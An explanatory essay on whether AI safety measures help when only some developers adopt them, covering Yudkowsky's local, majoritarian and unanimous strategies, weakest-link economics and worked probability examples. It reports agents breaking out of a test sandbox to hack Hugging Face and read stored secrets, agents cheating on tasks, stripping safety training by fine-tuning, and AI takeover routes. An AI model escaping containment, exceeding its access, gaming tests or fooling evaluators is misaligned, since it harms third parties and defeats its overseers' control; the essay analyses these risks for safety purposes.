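# Does AI safety work pay off when only some developers adopt it, and could a friendly singleton close the gap?

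## The problem: making some AI systems safe does not make the world safe

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of what it produces, such as tests, training techniques, filters and rules about who may use a model, is optional, and no one can make every developer in the world adopt it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey in the journal *Physica Scripta*, concludes that making only some advanced AI systems safe is not enough to avoid a catastrophe. It says a proposal also needs a mechanism to ensure that "most (or perhaps even 'nearly all')" of these systems either start out safe or cannot do considerable harm.

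Sotala and Yampolskiy called this a frequently forgotten point. It is easy to forget because safety in most industries is fairly local. A badly built bridge endangers the people who drive over it but poses little danger to the next town. They had in mind AI systems that might do serious damage on a global scale and kill ten million people or more, their threshold for a catastrophic risk. Such a system would also harm the customers of a more careful company.

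The claim takes up only two sentences of the survey, with no model or numbers to support it. How far it holds depends on how much damage one unsafe system can do when surrounded by safe ones, and people disagree about that. The claim leaves two ways to make the world safe: either nearly every developer builds safe systems, or something protects everyone else from the unsafe ones.

### The terms

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. A chess program that plays better than any human is still narrow AI, because it can do nothing else. An AGI could learn bookkeeping and then chip design without anyone rebuilding it.

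Alignment means making a system pursue what people want from it. This is difficult because instructions leave a lot out. In one example from the survey, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might follow that instruction by altering people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry mainly about cases like this, where the owners mean well but the system doesn't take into account something they care about.

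A safety countermeasure is any technique, practice or rule meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. The term is broader than alignment because a countermeasure need not change the system's goals. Examples include filtering weapons research out of a model's training text and a company rule that outsiders must test every model before it goes on sale.

The safety cost of a countermeasure, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the money, time or capability a developer gives up by using it. If the outside testing takes six weeks, the developer pays the testers' fee and goes six weeks without sales while a competitor is selling.

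Friendly AI is an older and more demanding idea. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to describe the design of a benevolent artificial mind, and the term now means a highly capable AI whose goals reliably benefit humans. A chatbot that withholds the recipe for a nerve agent because a filter blocks the answer is not a Friendly AI. A better candidate would be a system that ran a country's hospitals and could cut corners unnoticed, but didn't because its goal was the patients' good. Getting most human values right may not be enough. In an example from Yudkowsky that the survey retells, an AGI that lacks only the value of novelty might fill the solar system with minds that do nothing but relive one excellent experience.

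Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In a soft takeoff, this happens slowly enough for people to watch, object and make corrections. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "hard takeoff" to mean that an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. This could happen if cheap computers are already plentiful when someone writes the software, because the first working AGI could soon be running in thousands or millions of copies.

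Both fast and slow takeoffs pose risks when only some developers adopt safety measures. A hard takeoff leaves little time to fix mistakes. A soft one leaves more time but also room for many competing AGIs, and the survey raises the possibility that the winners would be those "least burdened" with goals such as respect for human values. Safety could therefore put the AGIs themselves at a competitive disadvantage, as well as their developers.

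### Why some developers go without

Even if every developer wanted to avoid a disaster, many would still skip some countermeasures, because a developer pays the full cost of safety and gets only part of the benefit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, states that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. The rest falls on people who never bought the product. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in safety. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's summary of the assessment, describes a difficult trade-off between speed to market and thorough safety testing.

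Some developers who have not adopted safety measures are no doubt waiting for better methods, but not all of them are. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with contributors from 13 countries, that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Their clearest example is child sexual abuse material. The science of protecting against it is comparatively mature, but developers have not standardised and adopted the protections, and safeguards are easy to strip out of a model, so even a large increase in research on the problem could change little.

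Figures on adoption are incomplete. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. This is a real change and covers many of the leading developers, but a framework is only a plan. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* adds that implementation can be mixed and is hard for outsiders to verify. We therefore can't infer how many companies have adopted safety practices from the number of frameworks.

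Safeguards are rarer outside the big laboratories. Of 375 AI tools for biology in a survey that BISI cites, only 3 per cent (about eleven) had any safeguards. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because many biology tools are small and specialised, and the count gives harmless tools the same weight as dangerous ones. The stronger evidence is that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open-source.

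Laws could require developers to adopt safety measures, but only within each government's jurisdiction. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, but Bengio and colleagues class the code as non-binding. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting openly published models. It did recommend that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later.

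Those published models are the last reason, and perhaps the hardest to address. A trained model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Developers disagree about whether to release the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed models at the frontier, while Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face favour open ones.

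After a model's release, users can remove its safety training with little money or data. In experiments that the same paper reviews, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than 200 dollars' worth of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens the protections, so a user can damage them without meaning to. Zhan and colleagues also removed protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A company can shut down such a service, but it cannot recall a model file that people have already downloaded.

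Llama 2 is an old model, but the problem remains. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of such models as irreversible. They estimated that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. On that estimate, even if every closed developer guarded some dangerous ability perfectly, an unguarded version might be available for download within about a year. They also described careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards, which makes sense, because a user cannot simply restore what the model never learned.

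When a model's weights are open, adoption of a countermeasure has to be judged for each copy of the model, not for each company. A developer can do everything that safety researchers ask before publishing the weights and still have no control over the versions that circulate a month later.

### Lowering a risk and ending it

People tend to confuse two questions: whether safety work has any value while some developers ignore it, and whether anything short of universal adoption can bring lasting safety. Answering no to the second question does not settle the first.

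An invented case shows how far apart they are. Suppose unsafe AI systems carry a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The more careful developers then adopt a countermeasure, the others do not, and the yearly chance falls to 1 per cent. If the yearly chance is h and never changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

The countermeasure lowers the chance of disaster over fifty years from about 64 per cent to about 40 per cent, and few public policies achieve anything so valuable. It doubles the average wait for the disaster, from fifty years to a hundred. But even with the countermeasure, the chance of disaster over five hundred years is more than 99 per cent.

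This result depends heavily on the assumption that h never changes. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total chance over all future time is only about 14 per cent. Lasting safety therefore requires the danger to shrink fast enough and not rise again, but it doesn't have to reach zero. Partial adoption could in principle achieve that, for instance if the holdouts gradually adopt safety measures or if the delay gives others time to build defences. More capable systems increase the danger, because the same careless developer can do more damage with a stronger model.

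Like the countermeasures in the example, real ones reduce a risk without eliminating it. Researchers mostly accept this and respond with defence-in-depth, which means stacking independent safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues compare this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which don't work every time but together cut infections substantially. Sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts could still get past the safeguards on AI models about half of the time, according to the report's second key update (2025), even though training against such attacks had improved that year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that software safeguards are useful for what they add to the other layers. Watermarks in a model's output, for example, cannot prevent misuse, but they make it harder to stay anonymous.

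The comparison with infection is weaker when only some developers adopt safeguards, because layers help when an attacker has to get through all of them. Someone who wants help with a weapon and finds five good safeguards on one company's model can try another company's model, or download one that has none. The five layers protect against the careful company's own accidents and against people who give up easily, but they do not protect anyone else's system.

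Some layers of defence work without the AI developer's cooperation. For example, if companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, they make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) now treats this kind of preparation, called societal resilience, as a separate pillar of safety research because, it argues, efforts at prevention have proved insufficient. These defences mostly help against misuse by people. It is much less clear how well they would hold against an AGI that was itself looking for a way around them.

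There are therefore two kinds of hope for safety work under partial adoption. The first is that partial adoption helps by itself, because each developer that uses a countermeasure removes some danger or delays it, and these gains are worth having even if they never add up to permanent safety. This view fits most current research and doesn't depend on a single decisive success. Judging by the arithmetic, it is weakest over the long run.

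On the second view, a single group could protect everyone by building an AI that was both safe and powerful enough to stop other developers' dangerous systems. The other developers would not need to comply. In a later essay, Yudkowsky calls this a local strategy, as opposed to a majoritarian or unanimous one. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a related argument about proposals to fit AGIs into existing law and markets. They argue that such proposals need strong enforcement against unsafe AGIs, and that some of the enforcers would have to be safe AGIs, because AGIs would eventually wield great power even after a soft takeoff, and humans and narrow AI could not restrain them alone. The most ambitious version of such a protector is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A friendly superintelligent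 machine could be a singleton.

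## How many developers must comply: one, most or all

Adoption can be partial in three ways. Some developers may not use a countermeasure at all. Others may use only part of it, for example by testing a model before releasing it to customers but not before letting their own staff use it. A developer may also use all of it but only some of the time, for example by skipping the tests when a rival is about to launch.

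How much a missing safety measure matters depends on whether the measures guard against separate dangers. A laboratory that monitors its customers but not its employees has still dealt with the danger from customers. But if it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then protects the weights poorly, a thief can copy the weights and remove that training, so it does almost nothing to stop him.

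Most of the argument about strategy concerns developers who do not comply at all, and how many of them the world can tolerate.

### One group, a majority or everyone

In "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky proposed three terms for strategies, based on how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so one defector or a small group can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only one concentrated effort with enough will, talent and money to do a particular job.

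Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noted that people still propose them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but their supporters need luck and decades to build a movement and defeat its opponents. He warned that history books make this look easier than it is because they leave out the movements that had no effect, which far outnumber those that had some. He thought local strategies were the most plausible in ordinary cases. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but it is much easier than changing the politics of the whole world. The comparison is fair only if the money would actually achieve the result.

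The blog post *Against Multilateralism* (srconstantin, 2019) makes a similar case without discussing AI. Plans that need many parties often fail because one essential party refuses, as with voters who do not want high carbon taxes. Requiring everyone's consent also hinders good actions as well as bad ones, while a law hinders only the harmful ones. But srconstantin accepts that people have good reason to fear small groups with powerful technology, who may be selfish or may not understand the lives they are changing.

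This danger remains even when developers have good motives. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider agents who all want the common good and can each take some step alone. If each follows their own judgment, someone takes the step more often than is best. When the step is harmful, the chance that someone takes it grows with the number of agents who decide on their own (EA Forum, *Unilateralist's curse*).

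Suppose that ten teams each have an AI that is not Friendly, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one team switches its AI on is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If a single mistake could be fatal, a local strategy needs one group to succeed before any other group wrongly believes that it has. Yudkowsky, in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, treats the mistaken belief as the deadly part, since builders who are aware that they don't know how to make a Friendly AI need not kill anyone.

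Which strategy could work for AI depends on how much harm one unFriendly system can do and how much protection Friendly ones can give. Yudkowsky described four combinations of these two factors.

| Scenario | Harm from an unFriendly AI | Protection from Friendly AIs | Who must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | A majority can protect people from an unFriendly minority | Most developers |
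| Easy local | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | One, working with human institutions, can stop any number of unFriendly AIs | One developer, not necessarily the first |
| Difficult local | The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past the same threshold can prevent hostile AIs or secure humanity's survival some other way | Whoever gets there first |
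| Unanimous | A single AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones | None can stop people from building one AI after another, or solve the problem some other way | Everyone, every time |

The majoritarian scenario resembles civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons. Most people cooperated, and those who didn't could do damage but not destroy the world. Yudkowsky expected that most AI researchers would not want to build unFriendly systems, and that once somebody knew how to build a Friendly one, others would learn from it. Governments could require researchers to publish their methods, or punish those whose AIs caused damage. Such laws would miss some mistakes, which is tolerable if the Friendly majority can contain the results.

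The easy local scenario could arise if human institutions could reliably tell Friendly AIs from unFriendly ones, because they could then give power to the Friendly ones and take it back if necessary. One developer's success would be enough, however many others failed. Telling the AIs apart may be the hardest part, because an unFriendly AI that recognised the test would have a strong incentive to pass it.

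Both scenarios assume that the first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky regarded the power of a single defector as a fact of nature that people cannot change. That seems too strong, because the damage one system can do depends partly on defences that people can improve, such as screening of synthetic DNA orders. His view is more convincing for a superintelligence, which might find a way around any defence people had thought of.

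### The first-mover effect

In the difficult local scenario, the outcome for all intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the character of the first mind to cross some key threshold of intelligence. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect and gave several examples of such thresholds.

An AI's self-improvement sustains itself, like a nuclear chain reaction, once each improvement leads on average to at least one more. If the average is 0.9994, the series 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … adds up to about 1,670 improvements, and then the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the series has no limit. Two nearly identical designs could therefore reach very different levels of capability. An AI that passed this threshold might become superintelligent within weeks, before any other project was strong enough to resist it.

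Another threshold is fast access to the physical world. In Yudkowsky's example, written before narrow AI could predict protein structures, one AI solves protein folding three days before a second. It then invents molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) six hours before the second does. With fast enough tools, the first AI could shut down the other project before its research produced anything. An AI might also take over the internet's computers first, keep other AIs off them, and then stop rival projects through economic dominance or blackmail. In each case only one project wins, even if the race is very close. Humans had a similar advantage over chimpanzees, which were close relatives but got none of the technology.

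Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but admitted he had no precise theory from which to calculate this. A reviewer of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) at the blog Bayesian Investor found some of the claims about speed implausible, but added that the argument only requires being first to be a big advantage, which depends only weakly on how fast AI improves. This is partly right, since a slow-growing AI could still win by getting hold of something its rivals need. But slower growth also gives everyone else longer to notice and react, so speed probably matters more than the reviewer allowed.

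A first-mover effect would make a local strategy possible but very hard. Somebody would need to get Friendly AI right only once and in one place, but they would have to do it on the first try and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

Belief in the effect may make this harder still. A company that expects the winner to take everything has more reason to drop a test that would delay it by six weeks. The research organisation RAND has modelled the race to AGI as a choice developers or countries make about whether to speed up, weighing a perceived first-mover advantage against perceived risks such as an uncontrolled AGI. RAND acknowledges that the model leaves out much of the real race, but suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

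Yudkowsky planned to make the first AI Friendly and, if no sharp jump came, to switch to making most AIs Friendly. He argued that preparing for a sharp jump, the harder case, is safer because a bridge designed for trucks will also hold cars. A strategy designed for slow-growing AIs could fail catastrophically if a first-mover effect appeared.

That is a good argument about engineering, but switching strategies could be difficult. By his own account a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so a movement that starts only once the jump has failed to happen may start too late. A group racing to be first also has reasons to keep its methods secret, but most developers can adopt those methods only if someone publishes them.

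### The deck of cards

In the unanimous scenario, any one AI might be able to destroy humanity whatever the Friendly AIs did, and no AI could stop people from building more. Yudkowsky was glad that this seemed unlikely, because he thought it would mean certain doom. He compared it to dealing cards one after another from a deck, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up no matter how many safe cards come before it.

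He applied the same reasoning to capped AIs, which are designed to choose not to improve themselves beyond a fixed point. Unless capped AIs can defeat uncapped ones or prevent people from building them, they "cancel out of the equation", because people will keep building AIs until one is a superintelligence, whether Friendly or not.

A little algebra shows what cancels. Suppose that each new AI has a chance a of being a Friendly superintelligence and a chance b of being an unFriendly one, and is otherwise capped. The chance that the Friendly one comes first is

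a / (a + b).

If a is 1 per cent and b is 4 per cent, this is 20 per cent. It is still 20 per cent if developers cap so many more of their AIs that a and b both fall to a tenth of those values, but a superintelligence of either kind then appears after 200 AIs on average instead of 20.

The result depends on a and b keeping the same proportions, and a longer wait could change them. Commenters on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the introduction to a series on the forum LessWrong, debated a version of this. One wanted to push unsafe projects towards building oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. Another asked what good that would do if unsafe AIs followed immediately. The reply was that an oracle would give people time to see that superintelligence was possible, perhaps take safety seriously, and run experiments. The sceptic then asked how long that period would last, and much of the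 case for capped AIs depends on the answer. Another objection was that safety guidelines for oracles could persuade developers that they had solved the whole problem.

Yudkowsky extended the classification to technology in general. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one completely tends to require unanimity. Anyone who wants more time before a dangerous technology arrives therefore has a better chance of slowing its development than of stopping it.

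### Weakest links and best shots

Economists had already studied a similar problem. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, and economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was simply the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other possibilities of practical importance. If x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions and X is the amount available to everyone, three of the rules are:

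- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Each tonne of pollution that a factory avoids makes the air a little cleaner, whichever factory it is.
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). If each landowner on an island builds one stretch of a dyke, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch.
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). If ten laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone can use the best one, the other nine add nothing.

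The unanimous scenario is a weakest-link problem, and the easy local scenario is close to best-shot. The majoritarian scenario is nearer to summation but has a threshold, because the Friendly AIs must together be strong enough to contain the rest. A first-mover effect fits none of these three rules, because the outcome depends on how careful the first developer to arrive is, and the care taken by later developers contributes nothing. Since care takes time, the most careful developer may well not arrive first.

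The rules also affect how tempting it is to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Suppose that protection is worth 5 to each of two developers, that each must give up 3 to contribute, and that they decide one after the other. Under the best-shot rule, the first developer can contribute nothing, because the second will then give up 3 for protection worth 5 rather than go unprotected. Under the weakest-link rule, neither is protected unless both contribute, so the first developer contributes, knowing that the second will then have good reason to do the same.

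*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theoretical prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best-shot. Participants made their choices in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction.

If every AI developer must comply for safety work to succeed, a developer who understands that has a strong motive to comply. But a developer who doesn't believe in the danger lacks that motive, and one such developer is enough to ruin the result. If one developer's success would protect everyone, each is tempted to leave the expensive safety work to others. Developers are less likely to let someone else win the race, because the winner would also gain wealth and power.

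### Ten developers

An invented example shows how much partial adoption can achieve. Ten developers each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a countermeasure cuts a developer's risk to 1 per cent. No developer can protect the world from another. If k of them adopt the countermeasure, the chance that the world gets through the period is

0.99^k × 0.90^(10 − k).

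The table compares this with a much smaller risk and a much larger one.

| Developers who adopt | Each risk falls from 1% to 0.1% | Each risk falls from 10% to 1% | Each risk falls from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 34.9% | 0.1% |
| Five | 94.6% | 56.2% | 3.0% |
| Nine | 98.1% | 82.2% | 45.7% |
| All ten | 99.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Share of the full gain with five | 49% | 38% | 3% |

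If each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe is small, compliance by half of them produces about half of the benefit, as under the summation rule. The result is much closer to the weakest-link rule when the risks are large, because preventing one developer's catastrophe saves the world only if no other developer causes one in the same period. If five holdouts each have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one almost certainly will.

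In the 10 per cent case, each new adopter multiplies the chance of survival by 1.1. The first adds 3.5 percentage points, and the tenth adds 8.2 because the chance is already higher by then. So majority compliance is not a reason to give up on the last few holdouts.

If the risk builds up evenly and all ten developers use the countermeasure for only half of the period, the chance of survival is again 56.2 per cent, the same as if five had used it throughout. Real lapses are probably worse, since a developer in a hurry is likely to skip the tests on its newest and least understood model.

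These percentages are useful for comparing cases, but they are not estimates. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic points out that there are no actuarial statistics for calculating a small annual probability of AI catastrophe, as there are for asteroid strikes. The comparison changes a good deal if the developers' risks are not independent.

Suppose first that all ten developers use the same training method, and that any hidden flaw in it affects all their systems. In the extreme case, a single event with a 10 per cent chance makes every unprotected system fail at once. The chance of survival is then 90 per cent whether none or nine of the developers adopt the countermeasure, and it rises to 99 per cent only when the tenth does. Partial adoption therefore achieves nothing, although the world starts out far safer than it did with ten separate risks.

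This can reverse when developers carry unequal risks. Suppose the leader carries a 40 per cent risk and the other nine carry 1 per cent each, the risks are again independent, and the countermeasure cuts any risk to a tenth. The chance that none of the risks is realised is 54.8 per cent with no adoption and 95.1 per cent with full adoption. If only the leader adopts, the chance is 87.7 per cent, which is 82 per cent of the full gain. If only the other nine adopt, it is 59.5 per cent, or 12 per cent of the gain. The share of companies that have signed up to a measure is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless it is clear which companies they are.

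A first-mover effect makes partial adoption look better still, in theory. If only the first developer across the threshold matters, each of the original ten is equally likely to be first, and a safe winner prevents all later catastrophes, then with five adopters the chance of survival is the average of 90 and 99 per cent. Half adoption therefore gives half of the gain. This would hold even if the risk without the countermeasure were 50 per cent, a level at which half adoption among independent developers gave only 3 per cent of the gain. But if safety work makes each adopter half as likely to finish first as each holdout, an adopter wins only a third of the time, and the gain falls to a third.

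### What time adds

So far the example has covered a single period, and developers will go on building AI systems after it ends. If the yearly hazard is a constant h, the expected wait for a catastrophe, W, is easy to find. One year always passes. With probability 1 − h the world gets through it and faces the same wait again, so

W = 1 + (1 − h)W, which gives W = 1/h.

With a constant annual hazard h, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/h years, so halving the hazard only doubles the wait. There is an even chance that the catastrophe arrives sooner than this average, within about 0.69/h years. At 1 per cent a year, that is 69 years, compared with an average of 100.

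If the ten developers face their 10 per cent risk every year, the expected wait is 1.5 years with no adoption, 2.3 years with half and 10.5 years with all. The wait is only about a decade even with full adoption because the countermeasure still leaves each developer with a 1 per cent yearly risk. Full compliance brings lasting safety only if the countermeasure is nearly perfect or keeps improving.

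Yudkowsky ended his chapter with a similar point about humanity. People who did not age would still not be immortal, because an accident would eventually kill them. To last a million years, a person would have to reduce the yearly chance of a fatal accident to almost nothing, which would mean never driving and never crossing a road. He thought humanity was in the same position now that it had nuclear weapons and might soon have worse. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the total yearly hazard would have to stay below about 0.7 in a million, or 0.07 in a million per developer if ten developers shared it equally.

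The hazard could also rise as computing gets cheaper, because people with less expertise could then build powerful systems. Yudkowsky joked about a Moore's law of mad science, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. In the example, the ten developers would become twenty and then a hundred, and each newcomer would also have to comply.

A constant hazard is certain to cause disaster eventually only if nothing else can end the danger first. In the card example, each deal had a 1 per cent chance of producing a Friendly superintelligence and a 4 per cent chance of producing an unFriendly one, so the Friendly one came first 20 per cent of the time. If some developers use a countermeasure that cuts the unFriendly chance to 2 per cent and leaves the Friendly chance unchanged, the Friendly one comes first 33 per cent of the time. That increase is permanent,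 even though the countermeasure only slows the danger.

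## How safety research can pay off under partial adoption

Safety research could pay off in five ways even if some developers ignore it. The adopters may include the developers with the most dangerous systems. A countermeasure may become so cheap that other developers adopt it voluntarily. Research may give governments something to require by law. Safe systems may help defend people against unsafe ones. And if disasters become less likely, people have more time to find better methods or reach an agreement. Any of these can fail, and there is now some evidence on how well most of them are working.

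### Reaching the most dangerous systems

A countermeasure does not have to reach every developer if a few of them account for most of the risk. In the ten-developer example, adoption by a single leader with a 40 per cent risk achieved 82 per cent of the gain from full adoption. This fails if the developers that do not adopt it have the most dangerous systems, or if dangerous abilities soon spread to them.

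Safety practices appear strongest at the companies with the most capable models, where adoption matters most, but even those companies got low grades. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest, and they also made the most capable models in data that the research organisation Epoch AI published that spring. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

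Five of the nine companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, and the reviewers told the other four to publish one. Some of the existing frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a project. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the wider industry, in which more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies but progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

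The grades measure safety only indirectly, because they rest largely on public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. A company with good internal safety practices but poor documentation would lose marks.

Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the safety startup Gray Swan, records how often AI agents (AIs that carry out multi-step tasks largely by themselves) cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. An older and smaller Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But another Google model was the best of all at resisting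 instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. Google's models differ so much that it makes little sense to count the company as simply an adopter or a holdout.

Dangerous abilities also spread. In a May 2026 piece listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. They used an index that combines many ability tests into one score, on which the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

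The true lag may be longer. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests seem to understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. Also, the index measures general ability, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower.

A dangerous ability may therefore stay out of open models for only four to eight months. Some makers of open models get little scrutiny. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was one of the strongest open models in Epoch's data, but the Future of Life Institute did not grade Moonshot in its index.

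### Adoption on paper and in effect

A developer can also have the right countermeasure but not be using it on the system that needs it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while looking for ways to pass the tests.

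The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as login credentials. No one had told them to attack either company. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

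OpenAI appeared to be one of the more careful developers. It had a safety framework, came second in the index and had invested in software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble. But it did not run this software on the tests in question. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended the safeguards on its public models to all of its internal tests.

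That omission seems to have mattered a lot. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, giving a model the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

These figures come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so the estimate of a day's warning may be too high. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their analysis did not cover the earlier warnings.

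OpenAI had a reason to leave some safeguards off, since a test shows little about the worst a model can do if the model refuses to try. This is a much weaker excuse for leaving the monitoring off, because software can monitor a model without interfering with what it does.

Staff also missed chances to act on warnings, which are useful only if someone has the authority and the inclination to respond. In late May, an internal team noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. Axios reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the employees on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

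OpenAI may not be unusual. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A developer's most dangerous system may well be one it hasn't released, while customers and outside testers mostly see released systems. The model chiefly responsible for the break-in was for internal research only.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above a certain capability can use tools during trial-and-error training or tests. The monitoring method already existed, but it took an embarrassing failure to get OpenAI to use it more widely.

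### Making safety cheap enough to spread

When no one can force a developer to adopt a countermeasure, research can still change whether it is worth adopting. A developer that looks only at its own interests adopts when

b + pF > c,

where b is the private benefit, p is the chance of a penalty for going without, F is the size of that penalty and c is the safety cost. The benefit to everyone else doesn't appear in the condition.

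Here are five invented developers, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| Developer | Private benefit | Expected penalty | Adopts if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells to banks and hospitals | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| B runs a consumer app | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| C publishes open models and is subject to the law | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| D publishes open models beyond the law's reach | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| E sells a model that refuses nothing | −5 | 0 | Never |

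Suppose the countermeasure is a filter that removes weapons research from training text. Developing it costs 30 million and running it costs 4 million. If each developer has to develop its own filter, the cost is 34 million and only A adopts. If a university publishes a working filter, the cost falls to 4 million and B, C and D adopt as well, even though no law has changed and no developer cares more about safety than before.

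E still refuses, because its customers choose it for its lack of safeguards. It would lose 5 million in sales even if the filter were free. Only a penalty could make E comply, but a cheaper filter reduces the fine needed. If the filter costs 34 million and the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed 390 million. With the published filter, it needs to exceed only 90 million. If research on auditing also raises the chance of catching E to one in two, a fine of just over 18 million is enough.

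Making safety measures less burdensome will not help if a developer still gains more by going without them and no one can punish the developer for doing so. It may also help less than expected if developers who feel safer take other risks.

Competitors lose little by sharing research on some subjects, such as how to assess risk and how to check whether a developer has kept a promise. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call these subjects "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Neither aircraft maker gains customers when the other's plane crashes, because passengers become nervous about flying in general.

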